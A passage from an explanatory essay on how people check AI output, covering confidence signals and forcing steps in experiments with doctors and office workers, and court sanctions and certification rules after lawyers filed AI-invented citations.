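The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light probably had the larger effect. A general accuracy figure applies equally to all six recommendations, so it gives a doctor no reason to check one before another. Participants in the face-matching experiment knew their system's exact accuracy and still could not tell which of its answers were wrong. The word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator had the same weakness.

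Doctors can use a light that changes with the case to decide where to spend their time. If six cases take an hour to read and write up, a 75-minute session leaves 15 minutes for extra checking, or two and a half minutes per case if spread evenly. If the light is red only for the three flawed recommendations, the doctor can spend five minutes on each. Tools that highlight doubtful passages apply the same idea within a text.

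The formula shows why this can matter more than a general warning. In the invented example from before, 5% of outputs contain errors, a check finds four errors in five, and each missed error costs £1,000. A check costs £10 on a quiet day and £60 at a deadline. Out of 200 outputs, 10 are wrong. Suppose the light is red for eight of these and for 19 of the 190 correct ones.

| | Outputs | Wrong | Chance of an error | Benefit of a check |
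|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 200 | 10 | 5% | £40 |
| Red light | 27 | 8 | 30% | £237 |
| No red light | 173 | 2 | 1.2% | £9 |

The 27 outputs with a red light are well worth checking, even at the deadline. But the light lowers the benefit of checking any other output to £9, which is less than a check costs on a quiet day. A reasonable person would therefore stop checking the others, which would save attention but let the two remaining errors through.

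### When the models share the mistake

The number of errors that get through depends on whether the rating models make different mistakes. If each of three models misses one error in five and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 20%, and using three models is no better than using one.

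One of the three raters in Qazi's second trial was GPT-5.1, so the raters were not fully independent of the adviser. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis because it learned something false about a disease may well rate that diagnosis highly. The other two raters were models from other companies, which reduces this risk, but they may have learned the same error from similar texts.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured in a simpler setting how often agreement is misleading. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer each medical question eight times. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A light based on agreement would have reassured the doctor about all of these wrong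 answers.

The figures come from repeated answers by one model. Three different models should share fewer errors, so the figures don't show how often Qazi's traffic light would fail. But they suggest it would fail most often on hard questions, where doctors most need a warning.

Wang and colleagues tried to expose shared mistakes by searching for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the model to reconsider. Depending on the model and test, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. A change was therefore some sign of error, but most wrong answers stayed the same. The researchers built a system that combined this test with a comparison of the model's stated reasons and declined to answer when the results looked doubtful. It answered a little over half of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were still wrong.

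Qazi's second trial probably made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers deliberately put the errors into the recommendations, and even GPT-5.1 could have identified some of them as wrong. A model is less likely to detect mistakes it makes itself, and other models may miss them too.

A falsely reassuring signal can also do more harm than no signal. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether the sources shown with each AI answer supported it. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the AI.

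The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly decide which wrong answers would seem well supported, so some of those answers may have been more plausible. Still, these doctors had to assess the sources before giving a final answer, which is more checking than a traffic light requires. A doctor who sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis has even less reason to hesitate. Before a hospital relies on such a light, it should test the light on errors the model made in ordinary use and count how many were rated green or orange.

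## Interfaces that ask for a judgement first or show where to look

A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice helps a doctor decide which advice to check. Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think before they accept any advice, whether or not it looks doubtful. It should help people who would notice an error if they thought about it. Marked passages and links to sources should help people who would check the advice if it took less time.

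Neither approach is meant to make people more sceptical, and many people may already be sceptical enough. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those asked about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, though they may overstate this.

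### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt a doctor's first impression. The alternative is to teach doctors about common errors in advance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites clinical studies in which interruptions at the time of the decision improved diagnoses more than teaching did. The paper then tests cognitive forcing on people using AI.

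Participants saw photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried one or two of these designs:

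- **No AI:** people saw only the photograph and the lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared at once.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same, but the AI also stated how confident it was when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

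The last three are forcing steps. The table combines them because they did not differ significantly. It also combines the two designs that showed the advice immediately.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
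| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing steps cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. But people without the AI still did much better on the questions it got wrong, and forcing steps did not improve overall results.

If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they probably did a little worse when it was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions with a forcing step and 72% without one. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing steps would do more harm than good with a more accurate AI. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, the same gains and losses would lower the share of right ingredients by almost four percentage points.

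The steps also take time. Someone who consults an AI 60 times a day would lose half an hour to 30-second waits, and might well spend that time on other work instead of thinking about the answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest steps only where they are likely to improve the decision a lot. This requires predicting which answers are doubtful, which the traffic light was meant to do.

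### Who disliked the steps and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. People rated designs with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for designs without them, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system often were not significant. The correlations are clearer. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worse with designs they liked and trusted more. An employer who chooses the software version staff prefer could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

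The researchers also measured how much people enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half who enjoyed it more, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. In the other half, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing steps could widen the gap between the two groups.

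However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The steps seem to have helped both groups reject the AI's mistake, but people who enjoyed thinking were better at finding a good replacement afterwards. They were also the group that liked the steps less than immediate advice, so in an office, the people who gain most from a forcing step might be the first to ask to turn it off.

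Users can also get through a forcing step without thinking. The researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because, on more than 55% of questions, those recruits chose to replace an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Online studies normally exclude careless participants, but an employer can't exclude staff who click through, so the average benefit at work could be smaller.

But professionals may need less forcing than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes three studies in which experts did tasks like their real work and showed much weaker signs of automation bias. Three studies are not many, though, and the trained doctors in Pakistan did considerably worse with flawed advice.

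### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems often write a plan before they draft a document, and a mistake in the plan can carry over into the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for such work. They gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising council minutes. They planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. If someone's written feedback accepted flawed work, the researchers counted it as over-reliance.

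Before giving feedback, one group only clicked "Proceed". Another had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A third chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that imagined a step failing. Only these two groups differed significantly in over-reliance, so neither exercise clearly did better than the "Proceed" button. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than the results justify.

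A regression in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. People who looked for assumptions had higher raw accuracy than the "Proceed" group, but in the regression their odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high (an odds ratio of 0.45). The regression also reverses the raw results for plan quality, with people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones. This could be because the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round in the model. If so, the regression would support the assumptions exercise, but the paper doesn't settle this.

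The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they tried the exercises. Six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred imagining a failure, and one preferred neither. One participant complained that imagining a failure "interrupted my thought process". But people often went back to the source documents while answering, even if they had barely looked at them before. This may be the most useful effect of the exercises, because thinking about a plan doesn't check it against outside evidence.

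These results don't show what people would do in a hurry. The main experiment lasted about an hour, and participants could earn a bonus for good feedback. People in the assumptions group often examined more steps than they had to, which someone with a deadline has less reason to do.

### Colours that show where to look

Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings about AI mistakes and responded better to guidance on how to check results. Colouring a particular number gives more specific guidance.

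In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on the language model GPT-3.5. Those with the language model took half as long and did equally well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, where the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of them chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Participants could make ten searches per comparison, but nobody who received a wrong answer searched again to check it.

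In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on the older GPT-3, which provided the probability it assigned to each piece of text it produced. One version of the tool coloured measurements red if this probability was 50% or less. Another also coloured the rest green, and a third had no colours. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. People rated the coloured versions slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

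The colours helped by prompting people to check again more often on the hard task. Among those who began by asking the tool for a full comparison, 15 of 31 people with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the second task, where the answer was usually right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 asked one on either task.

These follow-up questions went to the same model, so they were not checks in the sense used here. They worked because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the hard comparison. In ordinary use, a model might repeat its mistake. People who saw the colours were also more likely to complain about the lack of sources. A red number without a link makes people suspicious but gives them no quick way to tell whether it is wrong.

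MIT and Accenture, a consulting firm, tested coloured highlighting on work closer to an ordinary office job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the tool, which Accenture developed to highlight possible errors and omissions. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that 140 of Accenture's research staff had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output.

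Stackpole explains in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that the tool used three colours. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the answer listed things the prompt mentioned but the answer left out. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Some staff saw no colours, some saw orange and blue, and some saw all three.

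Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the full set of colours helped staff catch errors and omissions but slowed their work. Stackpole writes that orange and blue alone also made staff look harder for both kinds of mistake, without slowing them down much. Both conclude that two colours gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

The help with omissions matters because teaching Skitka's students about automation bias had not reduced their omissions. The blue list may have worked by reminding people to look for gaps, but it could contain only points from the prompt. Staff also had 70 hours for two summaries, so they were probably not in much of a hurry.

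Afterwards, staff in all three groups agreed to a similar extent that they were more aware of which errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that they overestimated their ability to find errors. It could also mean that the colours taught them nothing lasting, in which case they might miss as many errors as before once they went back to an ordinary chatbot.

### When correcting takes more effort than accepting

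Someone who finds an error still has to correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows that their work was no less accurate overall.

Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure beside it, supposedly extracted by an AI, which they had to mark as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to find and type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect", whereas accepting a figure took one click. The researchers scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

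People who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no effect on accuracy in a model that adjusted for differences between participants. The extra effort therefore made people more inclined to accept figures, right or wrong. This is a problem if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it often does. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the figures and others correct the rejected ones, so that nobody makes extra work for themselves by reporting an error.

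The formula for when a check pays can include this effort. If correcting an error takes *k* minutes, a check pays when

**p × d × (L − k × v) > c × v**

In the earlier example, the check had a benefit of £40 for someone who would bear the whole £1,000 loss. At a deadline, when a minute is worth £6, a 30-minute correction costs £180 and reduces that benefit to about £33. For someone who would bear only a fifth of the loss, the benefit falls from £8 to 80p. If the correction takes 40 minutes, this person would lose more by correcting the error than by leaving it, so they have a reason not to look for it.

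The experiment also provides some of the better evidence for scepticism. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more correct ones, but were still more accurate. Unlike Skitka, the researchers measured these attitudes before people used the AI, but they did not assign them at random, so making other people more sceptical might not have the same effect.

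People were also much worse at catching errors that took specialist knowledge to spot. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of people made no clear difference.

### Ten claims in five minutes

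Suppose an AI has written a short report with ten claims, each with a citation, and the user must send it in five minutes. Two of the citations do not support their claims. Reading the report takes one minute, which leaves four. Finding each source and the relevant passage takes two minutes, or 20 seconds with a link straight to the passage. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that anyone who reads the passage can tell whether it supports the claim.

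| Screen | What the user does in four minutes | Claims checked | Wrong claims found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Looks up two sources | 2 | 0.4 |
| Report appears after 30 seconds | Waits, then looks up one source | 1 | 0.2 |
| User must first judge every claim | Spends 15 seconds on each, with too little time left to look up a source | 0 | 0 |
| Three claims marked, one of them wrong | Looks up two marked claims | 2 | 0.7 |
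| Links to the exact passages | Opens all ten | 10 | 2 |

The forcing steps do badly because thinking about a claim can't reveal what its source contains, and they take up time the user could spend checking the source. They would do better with errors the user could spot by thinking, such as a total that doesn't add up. Showing the report only on request would take almost no time, but it wouldn't help the user check the sources.

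A forcing step could instead require the user to open each cited passage before sending the report. This takes three minutes and 20 seconds with links and 20 minutes without them. Without links, a user with a five-minute deadline would have to miss the deadline or bypass the step.

Marking doubtful claims saves time but leaves the unmarked wrong claim in the report. With both marks and links, the user could check the three marked claims in one minute and the other seven in another two minutes and 20 seconds. But they might assume the unmarked claims are fine and stop after the first three. Spatharioti and colleagues did not test how well people caught errors the tool left unmarked, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

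If a colleague has already checked an earlier version, the tool could mark what has changed since. When only two claims are new, four minutes is enough to look up both, even without links. This works only if the colleague really checked the rest.

Links are less useful than the table suggests if they open a long document at the first page and leave the user to search it. People can also open the right passage without comparing it with the claim, as some of the Berlin students did with their readings.

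Even a user who finds both wrong claims has only 40 seconds left, too little time to find better sources. A button that deletes a claim or labels it as unverified would let them deal with both in time. Without one, they would have to miss the deadline or send a report they know is wrong.

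## Lawyers and invented citations: training, sanctions and certification rules

Lawyers learn as students to read the cases they cite. They sign what they file, and a judge can punish them if it is false. In American federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The other side also has good reason to look for mistakes. Despite this, invented cases keep appearing in court filings.

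The problem became widely known in 2023 through Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury claim against an airline. A lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT and "continued to stand by the fake opinions" after the court questioned whether they existed, as Judge Choe-Groves recounts in a later case, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. Schwartz told the court he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases, and he had asked ChatGPT itself whether one of them was real. A short course could have corrected both mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to correct such mistakes too, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

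Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. It listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on invented material. The total includes people who represented themselves and may have had no legal training, so it is not a count of lawyers who ignored their training.

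### What the lawyers gave as their reasons

Richard Rollo knew far more about AI than Schwartz had. He chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm, and helped lead its internal training. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics course. Rollo used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool he was testing for the firm, to help draft and condense a brief in a dispute over legal fees. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the authorities himself.

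Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. Rollo admitted the next day that he had not verified the citations, and attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that Rollo then filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the brief still cited a real decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for a principle about the financial interests of people who manage a company on others' behalf. That decision is about spending company funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

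Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 in a ruling that Brinsa dates to 13 November. The court found a lack of care, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Rollo had already completed several AI ethics courses, so Will did not send him on another.

Neither Will's July order nor Brinsa's account of the ruling mentions a deadline or a shortage of time, so the case provides little evidence about time pressure. It provides more about training. Rollo didn't need to be sceptical when he corrected the brief, because his opponents had already told him which passages were wrong, but he still didn't make the argument match what the cases said.

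Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes the court's decision in Del Biaggio v. Bansen, a California appeal. The lawyer, Floyd, added AI-generated quotations to his brief during breaks in another trial, and later told the court he had had "limited time for review". His office had a protocol requiring a person to verify all AI output against primary sources. He asked his paralegal to check the additions, but she had already checked an earlier draft and understood from a short exchange that he had checked the new material himself.

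The judges accepted that Floyd had not meant to mislead them, but found the account of the mix-up vague. They also held that the protocol would have been inadequate even if it had worked, because California's guidance requires a lawyer to do the review. They thought he should have been suspicious of the quotations, which stated exactly the point he wanted to make but which he had not found when he researched the same question for the trial court. They ordered him to pay $1,500.

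In the third case, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court, with whom lawyers from elsewhere often have to work. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and none on him. The late arrival may explain why local counsel didn't check the brief, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers who had it earlier failed to check it.

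Adding signatures to a filing doesn't ensure that anyone checks its citations. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had violated the federal signature rule. Each had signed filings containing fabricated or misrepresented authorities that nobody had checked.

### Guidance and training

Lawyers learn from professional guidance that they should verify AI output before filing it, and from training why they should. They normally receive both well before they work on a brief where verification matters. A firm could monitor whether its staff follow the guidance, but a court usually discovers a lapse only after it has received a false citation.

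In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), which dealt with two cases together, the English High Court considered whether guidance is enough. In the first case, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. She denied using AI to find them, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research.

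Regulators and professional bodies had already published guidance on AI, but the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough and that more had to be done to make lawyers follow it. They called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether those people had met their responsibilities.

The judges based their conclusion on two failures and had no figures on lawyers who had read and followed the guidance. The conclusion is still sound in the limited sense that the guidance did not prevent these errors. It is harder to say what managers should do. Richards, Layton & Finger's brief was wrong even though the firm had a written policy and a widely attended course. Those measures would probably have counted in the firm's favour in the kind of inquiry the English judges had in mind.

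Will did not sanction the firm. Under the Delaware rule, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, and Will treated the firm's policy and training as such circumstances. This gives other firms a reason to train their staff, which is useful if training reduces errors. But if a firm can avoid a penalty by running a course, it has less reason to pay for a check that would catch the errors its lawyers still make after training.

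### Fines

A fine comes only after somebody notices a false authority and the judge orders the lawyer to explain it, which can take months. Rollo's brief was nearly ten months old when Will fined him.

Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch invented citations. They noticed the errors in Rollo's brief within days, but in a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the other side's reply to a company's motion flagged only one non-existent quotation. The judge had already noticed false citations in the motion and was drafting an order when the reply arrived, and the court described the false material as "readily apparent". Opposing lawyers are busy too, and one who expects to win anyway may not look up every case.

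An invented example shows how little a fine may change the calculation. Suppose a brief cites 20 authorities, each takes ten minutes to read, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Reading all of them costs $1,000. If there is a 10% chance that the brief contains a false authority and a 50% chance that anybody notices it, the expected cost of a $2,500 fine is:

**0.10 × 0.50 × $2,500 = $125**

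Even if any error were certain to be detected, the expected fine would be only $250. Assuming the reading finds every error, it would save the lawyer money only if being caught cost more than $20,000.

Being caught may well cost that much. A published decision can damage a lawyer's reputation for years, clients may leave, and a regulator may investigate. Most lawyers presumably also care about not misleading a judge. So modest fines don't make it rational to skip the reading, but most of the deterrence has to come from consequences other than the fine. A lawyer in the middle of another trial may not be thinking about any of them.

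### Certifying every authority

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The court adopted the amendment on 28 May 2026, and it took effect on 15 June. It applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI.

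The new clause about authorities is stricter than the clause on a document's merits, where signers represent that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so a signer who sincerely believed that a paralegal had checked the cases has apparently still made a false representation.

A judge can act on a breach on their own initiative or at a party's request, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The amendment adds no new way to find breaches.

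Several Florida circuits had required people to disclose their use of AI. An administrative order issued the same day, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), replaced these differing requirements and barred local courts from imposing them. One advantage of the statewide rule is that nobody has to know how a document was written. A lawyer who receives a brief at the last minute may not know that a colleague used AI, but can still check whether the cited cases exist.

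By contrast, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, a judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires an AI certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If they used AI, each must certify that a person reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and that the legal citations refer to real authorities.

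### The Tenth Circuit's human check

By February 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, had dealt with false AI-generated material in at least two cases (Colorado Politics, 2026). In November it became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule specifically about AI. The rule requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations in any filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court can enforce it from the start of 2027.

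Some of the penalties could directly affect the client's case. The court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike out the document, or dismiss the appeal. It can also impose a financial penalty or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

A lawyer signing under the Florida rule certifies that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, while one signing in the Tenth Circuit certifies that they checked. A lawyer who looked up nothing but happened to cite only real cases would satisfy the Florida clause, but would have made a false statement to the Tenth Circuit. That false statement would be very hard to discover, because nobody would have a reason to ask how the lawyer checked a correct brief.

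| Remedy | Who must do what | When | How a breach is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and training | Lawyers learn to verify AI output | Before they use it | The firm monitors them, or a false authority reaches a court |
| Fine | The judge penalises the lawyer | After filing, often by months | The opponent, the judge or the lawyer notices an error |
| Florida's rule | Every signer represents that authorities exist and are accurately cited | At each filing since 15 June 2026 | As for a fine |
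| Tenth Circuit's rule | The filer certifies that a human verified authorities and quotations | At each AI-assisted filing from 2027 | As for a fine |

Critics say such rules repeat duties that lawyers already have. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a similar certificate, and The Texas Lawbook published an objection that it was largely redundant and might lead to disputes about the certificate itself. The court dropped its plan in 2024 after lawyers criticised it, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving unchecked AI-generated material.

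Both sides therefore accept that the duty is old. A certificate might still help, because it reminds lawyers of that duty on the day of filing, when they may have forgotten their training. The word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator was also a timely reminder, but it made no significant difference. A certificate is stronger because the lawyer signs it personally and faces penalties if it is false. But lawyers who sign one with every filing may come to treat it as routine.

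### Why a signature does not produce a check

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for verifying it, and courts don't let the lawyer delegate that duty. Rollo could not pass it to a paralegal, and each of the five lawyers in Kansas bore it in full. Reviewers therefore can't divide the blame among themselves, which raises *L*, the checker's stake in finding an error.

It does not change the other quantities. Reading a case takes as long as it did before, and time is just as valuable to someone in the middle of another trial. Even a signer who is fully aware of being responsible may assume that a colleague has already removed the errors, as Floyd and his paralegal each seem to have assumed of the other.

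The signature also doesn't show whether anyone has opened the cases. To find out what had happened to Rollo's brief, Will had to order him, more than five months after the filing, to explain who entered the prompts, what he told the paralegal, which databases they used and whether any lawyer verified the text. A court could collect some of this at the start by requiring the filer to name the person who read each authority and to attach the passage relied on. Someone would then have to find the passage before filing, but the Berlin experiments showed that a person can open the evidence without taking it in.

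Accountability might work better if lawyers expected someone to examine how they checked their citations, which is closer to what helped the students in Skitka and Mosier's experiments. Currently, lawyers can expect questions only if someone finds an error.

### Looking up every citation at filing

Software could do the simplest part of the check on every brief. None of the rules described above requires this, but it is easy to see how it would work. A citation such as "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the first page of a decision. When a lawyer uploads a brief, the court's filing system could:

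1. pick out every citation;
2. look for a decision at that place in a database of published cases;
3. compare the name, court and year with those in the brief;
4. show the lawyer any citation that does not match.

The citation in the example leads to Mata v. Avianca. If a brief gave that citation a different case name, the software would flag the mismatch within seconds, before the judge or the other side read the brief. It would run this check regardless of how busy the lawyer was or what they believed about AI. The check would also help local counsel who receives a brief minutes before it is due.

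Charlotin already offers an automated reference checker called Pelaikan, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lawyers can choose to use it before they file, but a lawyer who assumes that the paralegal has checked the citations has no reason to. This is why it matters that the court's own system runs the check.

The system would have to search a list of actual decisions, because an ordinary text search can find an invented case in the ruling that exposed it. An AI research tool would not be a safe substitute, even one that retrieves documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

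The system would also flag some genuine citations, because new or unpublished decisions may be missing from the database. If it rejected every brief with an unmatched citation, someone could miss a deadline and lose an appeal over a genuine case. It would be safer to accept the brief, mark the citation for the judge and give the filer a day or two to supply a copy of the decision.

### Real cases that do not say what the brief claims

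Looking up a citation can show that the case exists, but not that it supports the argument. Brinsa reports that the cases in Rollo's brief were real, so they would have passed a look-up. A more advanced check could search each decision for the quoted words, which would have exposed the fabricated quotations in the first version of the brief. But the corrected version no longer had the quotation marks, so it would have passed both checks while still misdescribing the law. Somebody had to read Perconti to discover that it was about something else.

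Such errors seem to be common. AEI, an American think tank, quotes a February ruling in which the Fifth Circuit said that briefs now often credit real cases with invented quotations or legal claims, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Look-up may even increase the share of these subtler errors, since it would remove only the invented cases. A lawyer could also mistake a clean result for approval of the argument, much as a green light beside a wrong diagnosis might reassure a doctor.

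Older cases suggest that looking up citations would still catch many errors. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, analysed 342 entries from Charlotin's database and found that 91% (about 311) included invented cases or citations, which a look-up could have flagged. More than half of these also had other kinds of error, and finding one fake case might have led somebody to read the rest of the brief more carefully. But invented cases are the easiest errors to notice, so a database of errors that courts have noticed probably overrepresents them.

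Some mistakes don't involve citations. In Disruptive Resources, a patent case, a lawyer used an AI system to draft a brief and overlooked a one-page section while editing. That section proposed the wrong meaning for terms in the patent. He said he had "jumped from section to section" and believed he had edited everything. Looking up the citations would not have caught the errors, but a final read-through might have. He used AI to ease the workload at his small firm, but Judge Choe-Groves does not mention a deadline or haste as the cause. He found the errors himself and told the other side. Choe-Groves did not sanction him, partly because he had disclosed them quickly.

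### What a count of failures can't show

Defenders of training and sanctions can reply that 2,184 cases worldwide are a tiny share of all court filings. Brinsa mentions a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints from just four American county courts. The known cases equal less than 2% of that number, and courts worldwide receive far more filings. Most lawyers who use AI may well check its citations because of their training or because they fear punishment, and a database of failures leaves those lawyers out.

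A rising count would not show that they had stopped working either. If ten times as many filings used AI and each was 80% less likely to contain an invented case, the number of failures would still double. The database listed 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026 and grew by 639 over the next 128 days, or about five a day. Yet Henderson reports that Charlotin found a decrease in such cases this year. Both can be true, because an entry may appear long after the filing or even the decision. Charlotin attributes the decrease to greater awareness and better models. Greater awareness would be a point in favour of training, but the count can't separate its effect from that of better models.

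This reply is right about the numbers, but by the same reasoning a low count is not evidence of success. Charlotin notes that the database does not track all fake citations. It misses errors that nobody noticed and many that lawyers corrected before a court commented on them. The individual cases are more useful for showing how failures happen. One well-trained lawyer who did not check proves that training is no guarantee, but training could still prevent most errors.

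Automatic look-up could supply the missing figure. A court could run it on a random sample of briefs from before and after a new rule, and have someone check each suspected fake by hand. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case before the rule, the court would need about 4,700 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. Florida's rule took effect statewide on one day, so its courts could make this comparison with briefs they already hold.

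## Required approvals given in seconds: coding agents and insurance claims

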